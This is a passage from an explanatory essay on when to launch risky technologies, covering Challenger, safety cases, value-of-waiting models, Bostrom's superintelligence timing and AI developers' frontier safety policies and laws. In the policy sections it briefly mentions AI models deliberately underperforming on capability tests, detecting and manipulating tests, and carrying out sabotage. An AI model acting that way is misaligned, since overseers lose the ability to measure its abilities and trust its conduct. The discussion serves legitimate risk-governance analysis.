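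NASA could not fairly be expected to demand proof of safety on every point, because engineers always have some doubts about a vehicle as complicated as the Shuttle, and that standard might have grounded it permanently. This doubt was different because waiting a few days would have removed much of it. If a doubt would be just as large a week later, it may be a reason to redesign the vehicle, but it is no reason to wait the week.

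The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident called the launch decision "flawed" and put much of the blame on missing information. The people who made the final decision did not know about the recent history of the seals, the written advice against launching or the engineers' continued opposition. They also did not clearly understand a warning from another contractor, Rockwell, about ice on the launch pad. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Al MacDonald, a Thiokol manager at the launch site, did not learn until the launch that a Marshall official had not passed the engineers' concerns to others at NASA.

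A different burden of proof might also have helped with this failure. When objectors have to make the case against proceeding, a senior official who hears no objections will assume there are none, although one may have stopped two levels below. If the official had needed an argument that the seals would work at 30°F, its absence would have been obvious.

### Safety cases

Several British industries require such an argument in writing, known as a safety case. It must be structured and backed by evidence, and it must show that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Others have since adopted them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and AI developers have begun to borrow the method.

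To write a safety case, engineers identify the hazards, assess and control the risk from each, and state what level of risk is acceptable. They then divide the main claim into narrower ones and explain, often in a diagram, why the evidence supports each one. For the Shuttle's boosters, the main claim might have been that they were safe to launch at 30°F. It would have depended on narrower claims, such as that the first seal would close quickly enough in the cold, and that the second would hold if the first failed. Safe flights at 70°F support these claims only if engineers can also argue that the seals behave the same way at 30°F.

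A compelling safety case needs more than passing tests before release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm. Tests, such as simulated bird strikes, are only one part of the argument. Engineers should start the safety case when development begins and keep it up to date until the system goes out of use, because a case written at the end of development can no longer influence the design.

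British regulators prefer safety cases to detailed rules because a safety case suits unusual designs. The regulator sets the goal, and the operator explains how its plant meets it. The regulator still needs a threshold for judging whether the explanation is good enough.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want the system to be approved. Feakins and colleagues describe the result as "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what an organisation has already decided to do. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that the format itself invites confirmation bias, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather they look for ways it could be unsafe.

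The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006 is the best-known British example. A fire after mid-air refuelling destroyed the aircraft and killed all 14 people aboard, although the Nimrod fleet had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for decades. They missed the danger that caused the fire. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

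How much a safety case should reassure a regulator depends on how often someone could write an equally convincing one for an unsafe system. Suppose 10 per cent of systems are unsafe, and a capable team can produce a convincing case for 95 per cent of the safe ones and 60 per cent of the unsafe ones. A convincing case then lowers the chance that a system is unsafe from 10 per cent to only about 6.6 per cent. If independent critics with access to the same evidence find enough flaws that only 5 per cent of unsafe systems still have a convincing case, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent.

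## When to wait and learn first

A regulator who finds a safety case unconvincing can postpone the decision while people look for better evidence, rather than reject the system for good. A few days' wait before the *Challenger* launch would have had smaller downsides than most delays, and people would have learned more from it. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on whether people could undo a mistaken launch and on what they would learn by waiting.

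### A launch that could wait one period

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a probability *p* of containing a hidden hazard that would do 1,000 in harm. Launching now has an expected value of 20 − 1,000*p*, so someone who has to either launch now or never launch should launch if *p* is below 2 per cent.

Now suppose that waiting one period would reveal whether the hazard is real. Whoever waits loses the first period's benefit and then launches only if the technology is safe, which is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average. Launching now is better only if

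$$20-1000p>10(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p<\frac{10}{990}\approx 1.01\%$$

If *p* is 1.5 per cent, launching now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 9.85, so launching now is a mistake. It still passes the ordinary break-even test because that test compares it only with never launching.

The result changes with what people can learn and undo. The table shows four variations on the example.

| Assumption | Launch now if *p* is below | Best choice at 1.5 per cent |
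|---|---|---|
| Waiting reveals the truth | 1.01% | Wait (worth 9.85) |
| Waiting reveals 80 per cent of real hazards | 1.26% | Wait (6.88) |
| Waiting reveals half of real hazards | 2% | Launch now (5) |
| Only deployment reveals the hazard | 2% | Launch now (5) |
| The harm is 500 per period, and people can withdraw the technology after one | 2% | Launch now (12.35) |

If only deployment reveals the hazard, a decision maker who waits a period learns nothing and loses a benefit of 10. In the last row, the decision maker learns the truth after one period whether or not they launch, and launching commits them to only one period of harm. The prospect of learning therefore gives them no reason to wait, and the threshold stays at 2 per cent.

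A small trial can help when a hazard can be discovered only through use. If a trial with 1 per cent of users brings 1 per cent of the benefit and risks 1 per cent of the harm, running it first is worth 9.80 when *p* is 1.5 per cent, almost as much as learning the truth without risk. This works only if the harm grows with the number of users. A trial that could release something that spreads on its own, such as a virus, might risk the whole loss of 1,000 for a benefit of 0.1.

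### When a test should come first

Waiting can also be pointless because the risk is too high. A test that finds 80 per cent of real hazards is worth a period's delay only when *p* is between 1.26 and 4.8 per cent. Above 4.8 per cent, even a clean result would leave the probability of a hazard above 1 per cent, the break-even probability when only one period of benefit remains. The technology should then stay off the market whatever the test result.

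Pauker and Kassirer described a band of this kind for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. The doctor withholds treatment below a "testing" threshold, treats without a test above a "test-treatment" threshold, and tests first in between. Both thresholds follow from comparing the value of testing with the value of the other two choices. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a sick patient, *H* the harm of treating a healthy one, and *K* the harm from the test itself. The test is positive in a share *s* of sick patients and a share *f* of healthy ones, and the doctor treats if it is positive. Testing is then better than withholding treatment when

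$$p>\frac{fH+K}{fH+sB}$$

and treating at once is better than testing when

$$p>\frac{(1-f)H-K}{(1-f)H+(1-s)B}$$

The treatment discussed earlier has a threshold of 10 per cent when no test is available. Suppose a test is right for 90 per cent of patients with the disease and 90 per cent of those without it, and does a twentieth as much harm as needless treatment. The doctor should use it when the probability of disease is between about 2 and 47 per cent. If the test does half as much harm as needless treatment, this range shrinks to between 7 and 22 per cent. It disappears when the test does 72 per cent as much harm.

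A test can be accurate and still have no effect on a decision. In an example from the US National Academies, the probability of disease is 98 per cent after an abnormal exercise test and 76 per cent after a normal one. A doctor who treats when the probability is above 50 per cent would treat the patient after either result. Before delaying a decision to do safety research, it is useful to ask which results would change the decision and how likely they are.

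### What economists showed about irreversible choices

The economic theory of waiting began with decisions about developing land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. Development is permanent, but a preserved wilderness can still be developed later. They showed that the chance to learn therefore adds value to preservation, even for someone who isn't averse to risk. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

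Economists call the extra value "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the launch example with a *p* of 0.5 per cent, waiting is worth 5 without learning and 9.95 with it, so the quasi-option value is 4.95. But launching at once is worth 15. Information can therefore be valuable without being worth the wait, and people who argue for delay need to compare its value with what is lost by waiting. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes quasi-option value from the option value used in research on investment, which measures the net gain from being able to postpone. At a *p* of 1.5 per cent, waiting with learning is worth 9.85 and launching at once is worth 5, so that net gain is 4.85.

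Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that expecting to learn more about a risk justifies more caution in the meantime only under restrictive conditions. In their model, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on their total consumption. They choose how much to consume at the start, learn something about the toxicity, and then choose again. More caution here means consuming less at the start.

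Better information has two opposite effects here. People who will be able to adjust their consumption to the facts can expect to be better off later, so they worry less and consume more now. However, their later consumption will also vary more with the news, and that uncertainty encourages them to consume less now. The second effect wins if people are sufficiently "prudent", meaning that they save more when their future is more uncertain. For a utility function *v*, the condition is

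$$-\frac{v'''}{v''}>2\left(-\frac{v''}{v'}\right)$$

The left side measures prudence and the bracket on the right measures risk aversion. For the standard family of utility functions Jones used, prudence is (γ + 1)/*c* and risk aversion is γ/*c*, so the condition holds only if γ is below 1. Jones's examples had γ between about 1 and 3, and at those values expecting to learn more is a reason to consume slightly or considerably more now. Gollier and colleagues note that published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100. For some other utility functions, the effect of expected learning also depends on the particular risk.

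Irreversibility adds a separate reason for caution. If people can't remove a toxic substance faster than it decays, they may learn it is dangerous too late to reduce the stock. In a numerical example with γ at 0.5, the prospect of good information cuts initial consumption from 10 to 4 without this constraint and to less than 2 with it. With γ at 2, the two effects oppose each other, so more information can raise or lower initial consumption.

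The launch example avoids this ambiguity because it has no risk aversion and no gradual build-up of exposure. It fits an all-or-nothing release better than it fits the steady spread of a chemical.

Precautions can be irreversible too. If a country scraps its power stations early and then learns that their emissions did little harm, it can't recover the money. Gollier and colleagues cite work by Charles Kolstad in which this kind of irreversibility makes early precaution less attractive. So when people expect to learn more, they have a reason to prefer whichever choice they could more easily change later, and sometimes that means delaying a precaution.

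### Adopting a risky technology gradually

A new technology can also spread in stages, starting with the safest uses. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, and if so, some sectors won't be able to switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability at that point. In this model, every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so the best plan is to begin with the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows.

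In their illustration, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the annual damage in a sector would be one to five times its output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption of the new technology should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

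When a technology's potential damage is large, faster growth can justify slower adoption, because the potential damage grows faster too. Delay also matters less when growth is close to the discount rate, which is 4 per cent here, since most of the technology's value then lies far in the future and waiting a few years loses little of it. Where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption. Even in the main illustration, the formula implies that the least dangerous sector should adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years instead of 18.

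The particular timings deserve little weight. In the model, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so waiting sacrifices almost nothing in the early years. A technology that was already much more productive would be worth adopting sooner in the safer sectors. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread, but they accept that early use might speed up learning and justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans (2024) examines this question in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. If people learn mainly from use, a general delay also postpones the evidence they are waiting for.

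Firms that bear only part of the damage from a technology will adopt it too early, and sectors may adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from disinformation that does great harm to democracy. A single tax on the technology would slow adoption in every sector but couldn't correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve on the free market by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and letting the others choose when to adopt it.

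### How long to wait for superintelligence

For his 97 per cent limit on the risk of extinction, Bostrom assumes that the only alternative to launching superintelligent AI now is never launching it. Most of his paper is about the more realistic choice of how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. But during the wait, people keep dying of other causes and miss the much longer lives that a successful launch would bring.

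Let *m*₀ be the annual chance of dying before a launch and *m*₁ the chance after a successful one. Bostrom sets them at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If research reduces the risk of extinction at a continuous rate *r*, the formula in Bostrom's appendix implies that people should launch once the remaining risk has fallen to

$$P^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

At that point, the extra safety from waiting a little longer is worth exactly as much as the lives lost by waiting. The table gives this threshold and Bostrom's best waiting times for three starting risks.

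| Fall in the risk each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |

The acceptable risk falls from 97 to 1 per cent when the stakes stay the same and only the speed at which research makes the launch safer changes. If another two years would cut a 20 per cent risk to 5 per cent, the decision is whether to launch now or wait, and showing that the benefits are enormous does not settle it.

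Other assumptions matter less in most cases. When the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, discounting future years by 3 per cent lengthens the wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore advises moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing before using it fully. In one version of the model, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 per cent a year for five more years, and 2 per cent a year after that. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent. But the assumed rate of progress drops at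 1.3 and 6.3 years, so the lengths of these pauses come mostly from the assumptions. The general advice to pause when a pause teaches the most is sounder.

Bostrom adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of setting a fixed date. Testing lengthens the average wait in some scenarios and shortens it in others. In one, it cuts the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent, because people no longer wait so long for systems that look safe. The tests help only if those in charge are willing to act on the results.

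### What delay costs

According to Bostrom, 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day of its launch, a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths. A decision analysis that treats delay as harmless would leave them out.

Whether a year's delay is justified depends on how much risk it removes. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay prevents more expected deaths among people alive today than it causes if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If the risk is 20 per cent and a year's research removes a tenth of it, the delay prevents 160 million expected deaths. If the risk is only 1 per cent, the same research prevents 8 million. The delay causes fewer deaths if the technology would prevent only some deaths, or would take years to do so because new treatments need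 trials and factories.

Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It converts an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which implies about 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. Suppose research removes a tenth of the risk each year. Putting the real death rate of about 0.8 per cent into the same formula lowers the risk at which people should launch from 19 per cent to about 6. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait grows from 8 months to roughly a decade.

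Delay also harms some people more than others. People who are old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours an earlier launch.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the analysis leaves out future generations and consent. He thinks most people would turn down a very long life if it came with a large risk of extinction, and that nobody should take such a risk without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Counting future generations would favour longer waits. Bostrom argued in 2003 that it could justify even very long delays if they made extinction less likely.

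All these calculations assume that a delay produces the expected safety research. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could fail to do this. Work might move to less careful developers or to secret military programmes, or computers might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a sudden jump when it ends. Pausing too early may also make people less willing to pause later, when they would learn more from it. A leading developer that uses part of its lead for extra tests avoids some of these problems, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up, but this may also make the pause too short.

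A temporary pause can also become permanent without anyone deciding to make it so. When the planned date arrives, a little more time may always seem worthwhile, and Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. One protection is to agree before the pause what research it is for, which results would permit a launch, and which would lead to abandoning the system. If nobody can name a result that would change the decision, the pause has no value for learning, though it may still be worthwhile if it gives people time to make the system safer.

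## Thresholds in AI developers' policies and in law

Several AI developers have written down in advance which findings would make them add safeguards or wait. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which they would consider severe risks intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define a threshold by estimated risk, by a model's capabilities or in some other way. Companies have mostly chosen capabilities.

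### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is stated in terms of the probability and severity of harm, and a capability threshold in terms of what an AI system can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains the difference and compares both with thresholds based on computing power.

| Threshold | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
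|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | More than 10²⁵ operations used in training | Easy to measure and forecast early | Very rough guide to danger |
| Capability | The model can help a science graduate make a biological weapon | Testers can examine it directly | Leaves out how likely anyone is to cause harm |
| Risk | The chance of a cyberattack causing a stated amount of damage rises by no more than a stated number of percentage points | Concerns the harm itself | Nobody can estimate it reliably |

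Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. A company that sets its risk limit before testing will find it harder to justify accepting whatever risk the tests suggest. It can also compare dangers on one scale. If a model's biological risks would cause ten times as many expected deaths as its cyber risks, the company knows which to address first, a comparison that capability thresholds don't allow. A risk limit also leaves the company free to choose how to meet it, while a capability threshold tied to a list of safeguards can commit the company to measures that later prove poor.

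Their first argument against risk thresholds is that AI risks are hard to estimate. People can use a general-purpose system for vaccines or for weapons, so an analyst has to consider far more uses than for a reactor. A company that must keep its estimated risk below a limit also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Someone must also decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these.

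Capability thresholds avoid some of these problems because testers can watch what a model does. But a company could keep every promise about its capability thresholds and still impose a risk that most people would reject. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company would choose an acceptable level of risk, work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level under which safeguards, and then base its decisions mainly on those capabilities. American nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way, to decide which safety measures are adequate. Until risk estimates improve, Koessler and colleagues would let them inform a release decision but not settle it. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to choose the limit.

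### From a test score to an acceptable risk

A company that bases a release on a test score has to judge what the model can do, how likely harm is as a result, and whether that likelihood is acceptable. A specialist-level score on questions about laboratory virology is good evidence that a model could help make a weapon only if the questions resemble the hard parts of the work. A low score is reassuring only if the testers brought out the model's best performance and the model did not deliberately underperform. Users may also make the model more capable after the test by connecting it to other tools.

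The step from capability to harm needs facts about people. Let *N* be the number of groups a year that would try to cause mass deaths with the model's help. Let *s*₀ be a group's chance of success without that help and *s*₁ its chance with it, and let *g* be the share of attempts in which safeguards block the help. The model then adds this many expected attacks a year:

$$N(s_1-s_0)(1-g)$$

If *N* is between 1 and 10, the help adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to the chance of success, and safeguards fail in 1 to 10 per cent of attempts, the answer is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The extremes are unlikely to coincide, but if each range covers 90 per cent of an analyst's uncertainty and the three errors are independent and lognormally distributed, the 90 per cent range for the answer still runs from about 1 in 23,000 to 1 in 430. A better virology test would narrow only one of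 the three inputs.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed Bayesian networks for estimating cyber risk. A Bayesian network is a diagram of the factors that lead to a harm, with a table for each factor giving its probability under every combination of the factors that feed into it. When analysts get new evidence about one factor, they update all the others that depend on it.

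Suppose analysts initially put the chance that a model can run an attack unaided at 20 per cent. A test flags 90 per cent of models that have this ability and 10 per cent of those that don't. The chance that attackers breach a given company within a year is 5 per cent if the model has the ability and 2 per cent if it doesn't. A flag raises the probability that the model has the ability to 69 per cent and the probability of a breach to about 4.1 per cent. Without a flag, the probability of a breach is about 2.1 per cent. If the limit on that probability is 3 per cent, only a flagged model exceeds it.

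But the 5 per cent figure came from judgement. If it were 3 per cent, a flagged model would have a 2.7 per cent risk and also pass, so the test result would not change the decision. The network may be most useful for showing which guess the decision depends on, so that people know what to study next.

Even a precise probability would not be enough to decide whether a risk is acceptable, because that depends on losses and benefits, which a capability test does not measure.

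### How Anthropic's policy has treated uncertainty

The AI developer Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out the protections required at each level of model capability. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

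That policy included a sixfold buffer to keep a model from passing a dangerous level unnoticed between tests. Testers were to choose warning signs that would appear when a model had about a sixth of the effective computing power at which it would become dangerous. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more computation. With a test at every fourfold increase, a model just below the warning point at one test would have about two-thirds of the dangerous level of effective computing power at the next.

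Anthropic dropped its numerical buffer in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer needed. The company also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, which might miss new dangers or give warnings too early, and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each capability threshold. It doubled the interval between full assessments, from three months of improvements after training to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to develop better methods.

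The affirmative case put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to proceed, but it replaced a number that outsiders could check with the phrase "sufficiently far". Doubt about a measurement is normally a reason for a larger margin. Six might have been the wrong number because the science is immature, but that immaturity is a weaker reason for having no minimum at all.

In February 2026, Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite of what it calls a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). Earlier versions had promised to bring the absolute risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new policy describes a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research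 at the frontier. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

The rewrite therefore separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under these recommendations, a developer should make a "strong argument" once its models reach any of four capabilities. The table gives the recommendations from version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

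| Capability of the AI system | What the developer should argue |
|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
| Can stand in for the few experts able to develop new weapons of this kind, with effects at least comparable to Covid-19 | Even well-resourced groups will not become significantly more likely to cause such harm |
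| Has wide access to sensitive systems and some capacity for independent action and deception | The system will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely |
| Can replace or dramatically accelerate top research teams, with AI research as the present test case | No user or insider will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

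The phrases "strong argument" and "significantly more likely" serve as thresholds here, but neither is quantified. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. It expects to keep meeting the recommendations about known weapons and sabotage but does not guarantee this, partly because attackers adapt and models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

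Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard a capability can be to define. A company crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, a company has not crossed the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic's reason is that the trend might then simply continue. A company could therefore hand much of its research to AI without crossing the threshold if something else, such as a chip shortage, held progress back.

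Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. In it, the company must estimate the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether, and why, the benefits justify that risk. The policy calls this a risk-benefit determination, which is the break-even rule without stated values for the probability, the loss or the benefit. The chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final judgement, although their company would bear little of the loss from a catastrophe. Independent review is required if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would consider important. A trust that helps govern the company can also demand an independent review.

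Critics of the rewrite object that it dropped the old promise to pause. Under the 2023 policy, an outsider could name a finding that would oblige the company to stop, whatever its competitors did. Most such findings now lead to an explanation instead. Anthropic answers that stopping alone might leave the world no safer, and that it would still strongly consider a pause in cases the policy does not cover. This is reasonable if competitors would carry on regardless. It is less convincing for dangers from the company's own systems, such as sabotage by a model it uses internally, because a competitor's carelessness doesn't make that sabotage less likely.

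### Marginal risk and commitments that depend on competitors

Absolute risk is the whole risk a system poses, and marginal risk is the part it adds to risks that would exist without it. Suppose five companies offer models that would each give a terrorist the same help, and together the models create a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe a year. Withdrawing one model would change almost nothing while the other four stayed on the market, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero. All five can then keep selling, even though withdrawing all the models would remove the whole 5 per cent.

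Marginal risk is the right measure for a company that cannot influence anyone else, but it misleads when companies respond to one another. It also depends on the order of release. The company that releases first adds the full 5 percentage points, while one that releases a month later can count its contribution as zero.

Version 3.4 sets conditions for using marginal risk to justify going ahead. If industry-wide risk is high and the company relies partly on this argument, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors in its Risk Report. It must also explain how much the comparison mattered, what benefits come from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the report. The company has also promised to say when a model poses a significant absolute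 risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. These conditions make the company's reasoning visible, but they don't set a level of absolute risk above which it can no longer use the argument.

Anthropic also made three commitments that depend on what other developers do:

- If it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and there is clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
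- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

Anthropic's two commitments to delay require good evidence about competitors, and the company says it will often lack enough information to know which case applies. When it is uncertain about other companies, it therefore tends not to be obliged to wait. Neither commitment covers what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. The commitments would be more useful if competitors published comparable evidence, because proof that one company has good safeguards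 could then oblige another to delay.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also set its thresholds by capability. It covered severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reached the "High" level if it could make existing routes to such harm much easier, and the "Critical" level if it could open new ones. OpenAI required safeguards before releasing a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. The safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and company leaders decided whether they did.

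The framework allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the risks in the world had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, which is a low minimum if that developer has almost none.

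The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called its thresholds critical capability levels. Testers set an alert threshold below each level to get a warning before a model could reach that level between rounds of testing. Anthropic had used its sixfold buffer for the same purpose. If a model reached a critical capability level, Google DeepMind planned to write a safety case and release the model only if it judged that safeguards had made the risk acceptably low.

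The three companies use different names for similar arrangements. Each describes dangerous abilities fairly concretely and leaves its own leaders to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Whether to state an acceptable level of risk

None of these frameworks gives a number for the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) that the company would accept. Koessler and colleagues made this criticism in 2024, before the current versions existed. They point out that any company that releases a model accepts some risk, such as a 0.01 per cent rise in the chance that someone obtains a biological weapon. If the company never states its limit, outsiders cannot object to it, and staff can adjust it to fit the model they have just built.

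The numerical risk limits used in nuclear power and aviation are obvious candidates for AI, but they depend on evidence that AI developers lack. Aviation regulators could start from a known accident rate, and nuclear analysts can combine measured failure rates for pumps and valves. No comparable record of AI catastrophes exists. A person who misuses a model will also look for ways around its safeguards, whereas equipment failures are not deliberate.

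The usual reply to the criticism is that current risk estimates are too uncertain to support a numerical threshold. In the weapon example, an acceptable risk of one in 1,000 a year would fall within the analyst's range, so a company could pass or fail depending on which guess it preferred. The threshold would then make the decision look rigorous and give the company a reason to guess optimistically.

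The reply shows that companies shouldn't release a model merely because an estimate falls below a limit, but it doesn't rule out having one. A company can decide what level of risk is acceptable before anyone can measure the risk, because that decision is a judgement about values. A vague estimate can also settle some cases. British inspectors use a limit of one in 100,000 a year for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people. If a regulator applied the same figure to the weapon example, even the most favourable combination of guesses would only just meet it. The company would then have to strengthen its safeguards or explain why AI should face a looser limit than a nuclear power station.

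This supports the approach Koessler and colleagues recommend. A published limit would give the capability thresholds a purpose that people could debate, and the company would still base its daily decisions on evidence it can collect. A regulator can set the limit more easily than a single company can, because a company that alone published a strict limit might lose business to competitors.

### California and the European Union

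California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, turned some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the most obligations on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, including the capability thresholds they use. Anthropic endorsed the bill, arguing that mandatory disclosure would stop competition from pushing companies to cut back their safety programmes. It called the computing threshold an acceptable starting point.

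The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. This definition sets how severe the harm must be, but the developer still decides what probability of harm is unacceptable. A developer could publish a lax threshold and still comply, although the public would be able to see it. Anthropic's policy uses the term for much larger events, such as threats to human existence, and the company addresses the statutory definition in separate documents. An event that kills just over 50 people and one that kills everyone can therefore both count as "catastrophic", though the second would kill about 160 million times as many people.

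The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act's Code of Practice explains how developers can meet their duties. Companies that sign the Code must say in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and include a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities, improvements after testing, and safeguards that people get around.

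The Code thus calls for the kind of margin that Anthropic's buffer provided, but lets each company decide its size. Its list of uncertainties usefully separates errors that need different remedies. Better testing can reduce the first, while more frequent testing helps with the second. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Code is formally voluntary. But the European Commission has said that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and that they can count on "increased trust". A company that signs and then sets a negligible margin would have to defend it to the Commission.

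### The evidence needed to block a model in the United States

SB 53 does not address what the government must show before it can stop a model, and American lawmakers worked on that question in the second half of 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, at first dealt mainly with disclosure and auditing. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a duty for large developers to publish frameworks with thresholds for catastrophic risk, and for the very largest to hire licensed independent verifiers. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws.

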